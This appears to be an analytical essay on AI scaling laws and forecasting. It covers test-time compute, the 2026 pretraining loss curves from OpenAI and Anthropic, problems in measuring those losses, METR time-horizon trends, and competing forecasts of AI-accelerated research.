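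For a forecaster, the ceiling A is more like a bottleneck plateau than a floor, because it applies to one model, one recipe and one set of training problems, and a bigger model raises it. Choosing a recipe from short tests can also go wrong, since recipes with small batches and short answers look better early on and then fall behind.

### More compute for each answer

A trained model has a fixed pretraining loss, but its test score also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. The simplest way to use more compute is to make several attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Item Response Scaling Laws* averages this chance over all the problems in a test. The average depends on how the successes are spread across the problems, as the next table shows.

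| Attempts per problem | Success rate of 2% on every problem | 4% on half the problems, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |

The two models score the same on a single attempt, but after 100 attempts one has solved most of the test and the other has plateaued at half.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law for HumanEval that includes both training compute and the number of attempts. Extra attempts reduced −ln Q more steeply for models with more training. They fitted the law to at most 32 attempts, and its average error on larger runs and more attempts was 2.8 points. These scores count a problem as solved if any attempt works. That is reasonable for programs, because automatic tests can identify a correct one, but someone who asks for legal advice 100 times still has to work out which answer is right.

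The other way is to reason for longer before answering. Wei and colleagues report that writing out intermediate steps helped LaMDA with mathematics problems only when the model had roughly 100 billion parameters and had been trained with about 10²³ operations. They warned that such thresholds can move, and this one did when Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to reason at length. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, a 32,000-token answer from that model takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, 160 times as many as a 200-token answer.

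Their experiment suggests that allowing longer answers helps, since it raised the performance ceiling on both the held-out problems and a separate mathematics competition. But the experiment also changed the length during training, so it does not show how much a finished model gains from longer answers alone.

How much a model gains probably depends on whether it can correct its own mistakes. As with exact match, the probabilities multiply, so a chain of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, has only a 37% chance of containing no errors. If the model corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of finishing with none left rises to 90%. A modest improvement in checking could therefore greatly raise the score on long tasks, even if the model is no better at any single step.

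## Whether pretraining has flattened at the frontier

Most published scaling laws come from models much smaller than the leading ones. For years, outsiders had to judge whether the trend held for the biggest models mostly from rumours and product launches. Then, in November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of their main models. OpenAI's released models had barely improved on this measure for almost three years, with one clear exception, and then improved quickly in 2026. We can't tell from these curves whether a scaling law ever failed, because they plot loss against dates.

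### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers doubted that it was reliably better at tasks such as coding. Within days, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's expectations and that Anthropic's largest model was behind schedule. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that "there is no wall". A month later, Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute kept growing while the data available from the internet was limited.

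The Information described how good Orion seemed to the people testing it, while Sutskever's talk was about a shortage of data. Nobody published the losses from the big runs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the runs had missed the loss that scaling laws predicted, or had reached it and still disappointed people. The second is quite possible, since the absolute gains along a power law keep shrinking.

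OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. According to losses OpenAI has since published, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08 nats per token, and GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by about 0.034. The second improvement was less than half as large, which fits the press reports. Showing that GPT-4.5 fell short of a scaling law would also require its training compute and the loss OpenAI had forecast for it, and OpenAI has published neither.

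### OpenAI's losses

Pachocki published the losses to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits for their models. The losses are for 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured every loss on the same held-out text from its own codebase.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve") gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

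Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models. The first falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as steeply. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten.

The first line fits its own period poorly because much of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After that, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, so OpenAI's main releases improved by less than 0.01 in about two years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that even GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, differed little. If the fit began at GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, the first line would be flatter and the ratio larger. We should therefore trust the direction of the change much more than the figure of seven.

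Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the same chart as confirming that pretraining never stalled. That is clearly right for 2026 but harder to defend for 2023 to 2025, although the line for released models can be flat even when nothing is wrong with pretraining. A developer can use better methods to build a smaller, cheaper model with the same loss, and OpenAI did sell GPT-4o at a much lower price than GPT-4. Several products can also share one pretrained model. This is probably why GPT-4o and o1 have almost exactly the same loss, and if so, two of the points on the flat stretch come from a single pretraining run.

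### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now the company's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve that goes back to Claude 1. These are some of its values, as 机器之心 lists them:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
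| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of different companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code and in its own units. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 therefore doesn't mean it is three times as good as GPT-3.5, whose loss is 0.99. The unit alone can make a threefold difference. If a model's total loss on a ten-character line is 3 nats and its tokenizer splits the line into three tokens, the loss is 1.0 per token but 0.3 per character.

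Even comparing the shapes of the curves requires some care, because the two sets of code have different floors, and a curve flattens earlier if its floor is closer.

Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026, though by less. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year between March 2023 and April 2026, then by 0.043 a year from April to the internal model of November, roughly twice as fast. That overstates the change because it compares an announced model with an unannounced one. The internal model of August already had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, so internal models reach a given loss earlier than the products do. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.013 in at most seven months, or at least 0.022 a year, which may be hardly faster than before.

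METR has updated its analysis to include Anthropic's loss curve, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

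### Whether the drop is a measurement artifact

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of the company's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI says the amount of held-out text is small.

A small test set causes random error. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard error of the average is about 0.006 with 100,000 tokens and 0.02 with 10,000. The true errors would be somewhat larger, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. But all the models are tested on the same text, so much of the error cancels when we compare two of them. The fall in 2026 is about 0.14, which is far too big for this error to explain. The difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3 could easily be noise.

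Tokenizers are a more subtle problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to another, o200k. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's numbers may not correct for this. Imagine a piece of code that takes 1,000 tokens under the old system and 950 under the new one:

- GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token adds up to 910 nats for the whole piece.
- GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token adds up to 859 nats.

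GPT-4o would then be about 6% better at predicting the same code, even though its loss per token is less than 1% lower. The 5% difference in token counts is invented, but if it were true, the fall before 2026 would be about twice as steep and METR's ratio about half as large. The drop would remain, because the switch happened in 2024. OpenAI could settle this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer.

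Differences in training and testing can also distort measured losses. Kaplan warns that if developers agree to a limit on loss, they could make their losses look worse while barely harming the finished product. They might, for instance, change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. OpenAI's 13 models span about four years, and the same differences could have arisen among them by accident, though nobody has suggested that OpenAI introduced them on purpose.

 

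The most serious doubt is about the text, which is all code from one company. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from many kinds of text, because a model's perplexity on one kind may not carry over to others. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, its models' loss on code would fall faster than their loss on novels or medical papers. The models would really be better at predicting code, but the drop would exaggerate the improvement in pretraining as a whole. Raschka expects some future gains to come from decisions such as how much code to include.

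Anthropic's curve reduces some of these doubts. Anthropic tested its own models on its own text, so an error in OpenAI's measurements can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. A shift towards code could explain both results, because both companies test on code. Testing the same models on several kinds of text would show how much of the drop is general.

### Delayed fixes or a faster pace

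If the drop is real, it may still be a one-off. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems all at once. The bend in METR's plot coincides with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

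On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the research it had accumulated, and then trained several larger models on computers it had not been able to use fully before. The timing is plausible, since gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months. The account relies partly on guesses about which model is which, and gw offers it as the best explanation so far, not as an established fact.

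Pachocki also seems to see progress as uneven, since he writes that a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. Anthropic's curve also fits gw's account fairly well. Anthropic had less catching up to do because its loss had kept falling before 2026, so its curve bends less. But the account does not explain why Anthropic's curve bends at all, so there may have been a general acceleration as well.

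The two readings imply different future rates of progress. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.229 in about four years, or 0.057 a year. If the steep year's drop included progress made during the flat years, this average is a better guide to future progress than either of METR's slopes.

| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Time for released models to go from 0.761 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
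| METR's line before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.8 years |
| Average since GPT-3.5 | 0.057 | 13 months |
| METR's line after February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months |

OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, is about two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the steepest line. This gap fits a continuing fast pace, if OpenAI releases its models a couple of months after training them, but it also fits the last stage of a catch-up. One model isn't enough to tell which reading is right, though a few more releases in 2027 probably would be.

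### Why loss against date is not a scaling law

Between two releases, a developer usually changes both its compute and its methods, whereas a scaling law holds the methods fixed. A simple formula separates the two:

L = E + A·(gC)^(−α)

C is the compute used in the training run, and g is the method's efficiency relative to a reference method, so at g = 4 each operation achieves as much as four of the reference's. E is the loss floor, and A and α are constants. More compute moves a model along the curve, while better data and algorithms raise g, which shifts the whole curve so that the same compute gives a lower loss.

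A plot of loss against date reflects only the product gC, the method's efficiency times the compute used. If a developer makes its method four times as efficient and uses a quarter of the compute, the loss stays the same, so the plot is flat even though the method has improved rapidly. If the developer then uses the better method with its full compute budget, the loss drops suddenly, although neither α nor E has changed. This could explain OpenAI's flat years and steep year.

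Even the growth of gC is hard to read from the plot, because it depends on the floor. The next table shows how much gC would have to grow for the loss to fall from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, assuming an exponent α of 0.15.

| Assumed floor | Growth in gC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times |
| 0.4 | 9 times |
| 0.6 | 66 times |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its code, and OpenAI may not know it either. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That would be a big improvement, but the models would still differ in data and methods, so a line through the points would not strictly be a scaling law.

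A plot against dates also reflects decisions unrelated to what is technically possible. In late November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If Anthropic's curve is flat for part of 2027, that delay may be part of the reason.

### How much comes from data and how much from algorithms

Anthropic has indicated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Kaplan says that outsiders have usually overestimated the company's training compute, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability.

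This makes it unlikely that Anthropic's loss fell only because its runs became enormous. But the company gave only an upper limit, and only for most of its models, and the exceptions could include those with the lowest losses. It also hasn't published the compute of its earlier models, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much g has risen.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the two parts of g directly, at a much smaller scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public text dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 and differ in architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and end with much larger and more carefully filtered web scrapes. They trained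 models on combinations of recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ operations.

Patel and Han scored these models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than comparing their loss, because each collection would favour a different test text. The 12-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from models, mentioned earlier, come from these scores and apply at 10¹⁹ operations. The two gains hardly depended on each other, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

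If the gains are independent, they multiply to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han say that data brought 3.24 times the gains of better models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because the gains multiply, comparing their logarithms is more natural, and by that measure data account for about two-thirds of the total.

These figures may not carry over to leading models, which use up to about ten million times more compute. Patel and Han think that small models benefit especially from clean data because they have so little capacity to waste. They also think that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible. As models grow, gradients can explode or vanish and memory can run out. An old recipe that works at 10¹⁹ operations might fail at 10²⁵, and a factor of 3.7 measured on small models can't reflect that. The choice of benchmarks could also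 favour data, because some newer filters select text according to whether it improves a model's performance.

### The same loss with different abilities

In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster than before, but scores on general measures of ability did not start rising correspondingly faster. Earlier, scores had started rising faster without a matching acceleration in the fall of loss. The table uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

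| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Kaplan attributes gains like this to large-scale reinforcement learning, which has its own scaling curves. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Pachocki partly agrees, noting that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its perplexity.

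Loss is still informative when models have had similar later training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked the reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher than the other. Kaplan thinks loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, while further training determines how much more it can do.

On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested why the trend in loss broke and the trend in ability did not. Techkoll describes their note, which METR labels as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. They propose that a model's score depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how well it uses many tokens, for example by reasoning at length. The Epoch index and METR's own index let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in either skill raises the score. If OpenAI's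 progress came mostly from better use of tokens at first and mostly from pretraining later, its scores could rise steadily throughout.

The numbers in the table fit this idea. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the score rose at about 24 points a year with almost no change in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it rose at about 17 points a year while the loss fell by 0.141.

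The indices have also had trend breaks, but not at the same time as the break in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds an acceleration that roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that was still growing in late 2026, breaks this down by company. OpenAI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Some people credit the later break to AI agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning caused both breaks, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

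A test that limits how many tokens a model can use would be a good check on METR's explanation. If the explanation is right, scores on such a test should have risen slowly while OpenAI's loss was flat and faster in 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* comes close to testing the first prediction. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2 and gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of setting. That could also explain the lack of acceleration, so the scores of 2026 models are a more important check.

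## What this means for forecasts about much larger models

A forecast about a much larger model usually extends either a learning curve or a trend over calendar time. A learning curve flattens when some resource runs short or the error nears its floor. A trend over time can continue past both limits if developers find a new method, but it can also stop for lack of money when neither limit has been reached.

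### The 2019 projections

In 2019, Hestness and colleagues extended the Baidu power laws to the targets described earlier, such as 2.48 nats per word for language and 5% error for images. They used the amount of data each target needed to work out the number of parameters, and estimated how long one pass over that data would take on a single chip similar to Nvidia's V100 but with unlimited memory.

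| Task | Data needed | Parameters needed | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 77 billion words | 23.8 billion | 84 years |
| Predicting the next character | 3.4 trillion characters | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 97 billion word pieces | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 14 billion characters | 727 million | 93 days |
| Image classification | 103 million images | 732 million | 84 days |

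These projections extrapolate further than they seem to. The 971-fold increase in data for character models is measured from the best system of the time, which used a whole collection of text. The Baidu runs used to fit the power law had at most 4% of that collection, so the target requires about 24,000 times as much data as the largest of those runs. For word models, it requires about 250 times as much.

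Developers reached the projected scale quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than any model in the table. The character model would need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. Running thousands of chips in parallel cut training time from centuries to weeks. Hestness and colleagues had already outlined how 2,048 chips could train a smaller word model at about seven days per pass through the data.

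Google's 2022 image model CoCa missed the projected 5% error target on ImageNet, getting 9% of the images wrong. It had 2.1 billion parameters and trained on several billion pictures, far more of both than the projection called for. Those pictures came from other sources, so this isn't a clean test of the power law, but wrong labels in ImageNet make an error floor above 5% plausible.

Word models, by contrast, did better than projected for the same amount of data. Transformer-XL reached 3.08 nats on the same billion-word benchmark in January 2019, down from the 3.37 that the projection started from. By the Baidu exponent, that improvement should have taken about four times the data, but a better architecture covered a third of the distance to the target without any more text. The projections therefore contain two errors that partly cancel, because they leave out both the floor and improvements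 in methods.

### From loss to human-level work

The 2019 targets were error rates, which say little about what a language model could do for an employer. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to close that gap in 2023 with a method they called the Direct Approach. They imagine a judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge needs a whole scientific paper's worth of text to become confident, the model can presumably write something that does the job of a paper. The argument has five steps:

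1. Fit a scaling law and subtract its floor, which leaves the reducible loss R.
2. Work out how fast an ideal judge learns. If a person wrote the text, evidence for that builds up at R nats per token on average. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9, or 2.2 nats, so the judge needs about 2.2/R tokens.
3. Allow for human judges being slower than ideal ones, by a factor s.
4. Choose a length K that represents human-level work, and solve for the reducible loss: R = 2.2s/K.
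5. Use the scaling law again to find how much compute brings the loss that low.

If K = 10,000 tokens and s = 10, values chosen only for illustration, the reducible loss has to fall to 0.0022. DeepMind's original Chinchilla constants and Epoch AI's later refit give very different estimates of the compute this requires, even if the developer splits it optimally between parameters and tokens.

| Constants | Reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget | Exponent for compute | Operations needed |
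|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.224 | 0.155 | 5.5 × 10³⁶ |
| Refitted | 0.157 | 0.178 | 1.5 × 10³⁴ |

The answers differ by a factor of about 380, mostly because of a software error. The exponent matters most when extrapolating this far. Lowering the refitted exponent alone from 0.178 to 0.160 multiplies the estimated compute by 15.

The floor is too uncertain for the first step. The refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03, about 14 times the reducible loss that the example requires, so nobody could tell from a measured loss whether a model had reached that level. Even for Chinchilla, the ideal judge would need to read anywhere from 10 to 23 tokens, depending on where the floor lies in its 95% confidence interval. The fifth step also assumes that data keep growing with compute, but with the refitted constants the example takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, more than 500 times the estimated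 stock of public human text.

The second step is mathematically sound if R is right. The third and fourth are guesses about people and jobs, and better curve fitting would not improve them.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered the result as an upper bound, because a model may do useful work long before its prose becomes hard to tell from a person's. This makes the method hard to refute, but the bound is so high that it rules out very little. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations, and the bound of 10³⁴ is more than a hundred million times higher.

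### Trends over calendar time

Most forecasters now extrapolate a measure of ability over time instead of predicting loss. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. People and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and METR measures a task's length by how long people need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the original trend, from 2019 to 2025, at one doubling of the time horizon about every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated shorter doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The choice of rate has a large effect on a long forecast. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 35, and a four-month one by 512.

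The doubling rate seems well measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are much less certain and could all be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But that is only 1.2 doublings, which at four months each would move the date of a forecast by about five months.

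A larger doubt concerns what a doubling of the time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved at a steady rate, its time horizon would grow quickly through the flat range and more slowly after it, and a forecaster who fitted a line to the fast part would overestimate later growth.

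The data are also thinnest for long tasks. In the January update, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the trend continues for tasks whose results can be checked, but it may be a poor guide to work that depends on judgment.

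These trends depend on new methods and continued spending, so a floor on pretraining loss would not determine whether they continue. Some of the past growth came from letting models reason in writing before they answer. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that without such reasoning the horizon doubled only about once a year. Someone who had tracked only progress without written reasoning would have badly underestimated the headline trend.

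Spending depends largely on revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady three to four times a year and Anthropic at about ten, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

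### One break per company

The same thing may have happened to ability. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Extending that slower trend from the best non-reasoning model of September 2024 would have given a score of about 143 for June 2026. The best model in June 2026 scored 162, a difference equal to more than three years of progress at the slower rate.

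OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist argues from this that each company sped up once, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice. OpenAI led the field for a while after its trend steepened, so its slope became the frontier's slope. Anthropic, whose earlier slope was the higher of the two, then caught up after its own trend steepened. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if its pace had doubled once because of reasoning and again because AI agents were helping with research.

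The scores that Epoch AI publishes roughly support this. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. The second period lasts only eight months and each score is uncertain by about 3 points, so the ratio between the two rates could easily be closer to 1.3 or to 2. We also can't tell the cause of the break from its timing, because reinforcement learning and help from AI agents could both have arrived at Anthropic in late 2025.

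For a forecaster, the cause of the break matters more than its size. A new training method raises the slope once, but if AI is speeding up its own development, each gain should bring the next one sooner and the slope should keep rising.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The most prominent forecast of the second kind comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. The group's main new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

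Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of that acceleration and conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, which they define roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

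| What the method extends | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Recent gains in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up in software research for each point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
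| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The update's authors all expect the milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they mostly extrapolate from the same period of fast progress, largely at one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

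The February date has a particular weakness, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Filtering the model to match that speed-up keeps only its rarest runs, and a model that gave the speed-up such a low probability may be wrong in ways that filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the speed-up was surprising and look for causes, but reach no strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

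If nostalgebraist is right, the February date loses the most credibility, because it assumes that AI is causing the speed-up and that the speed-up will grow. The straight-line forecast assumes only that the current pace will continue.

The group's earlier revisions show that its forecasts depend heavily on a few judgments. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that an AI would need to replace human programmers from three years to one, after a new model impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

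*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace described in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. By November they thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. To their credit, they have revised their forecasts in both directions as the evidence changed, but a forecast that moves this much in nine months should carry wide error bars.

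### The case for a slowdown

In the Stanford AI100 study, a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Constantin (2026) summarizes its November 2026 report in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel attributes the main advances of the past five years to scaling up compute and data, but argues that these inputs now limit further scaling because new high-quality data are running short and compute for the largest models costs too much. It adds that AI's economic benefits don't yet show in macroeconomic data or company returns, which would make the spending harder to sustain. It expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

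The panel is forecasting a change in where progress comes from, and it leaves open whether progress will slow. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), published by Stanford HAI, which also runs AI100, states that capability "is not plateauing" and is accelerating. Both can be right, because the panel's forecast is about what goes into models and the report's claim is about what they can do. But the panel's view of pretraining fits poorly with the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published, which fell faster in 2026.

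Toby Ord argues from the scaling laws that each further gain requires far more compute than the last. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan's team measured in 2020, halving a language model's loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. A straight line on log-log axes can make this growth in compute look like steady success. Ord has made a similar point about running costs, which for some models are already close to the hourly cost of a person. A model might therefore extend the time-horizon trend by completing a long task at a price no employer would pay.

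The arithmetic is right, but halving the whole loss is the wrong measure, because much of the loss is irreducible. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, halving the reducible part takes about 49 times the compute. Better methods can provide some of that increase. If the efficiency gain of 1.9 times a year that Patel and Han measured on small models held for large ones, it would provide the full factor of 49 in about six years with no extra compute. The revenue figures also show that customers have been willing to pay so far. Ord's argument is strongest against anyone who expects scale alone to bring constant gains at constant cost.

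Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, doubts that AI's help with its own development will lead to runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest model of the feedback, each 1% improvement in AI brings a further g%, and the improvement sustains itself if g is 1 or more. Naam's estimate corresponds to a g between 0.1 and 0.2. Each round of improvement is then smaller than the last, and the total gain is only 1/(1 − g) times the first improvement, or 1.11 to 1.25 times.

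METR's report, which came out six weeks later, is the main evidence on the other side. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. But a company can work twice as fast with AI and still have a feedback loop that fades, so one measurement of speed is not enough. Several over the next year would show whether the speed-up is still growing.

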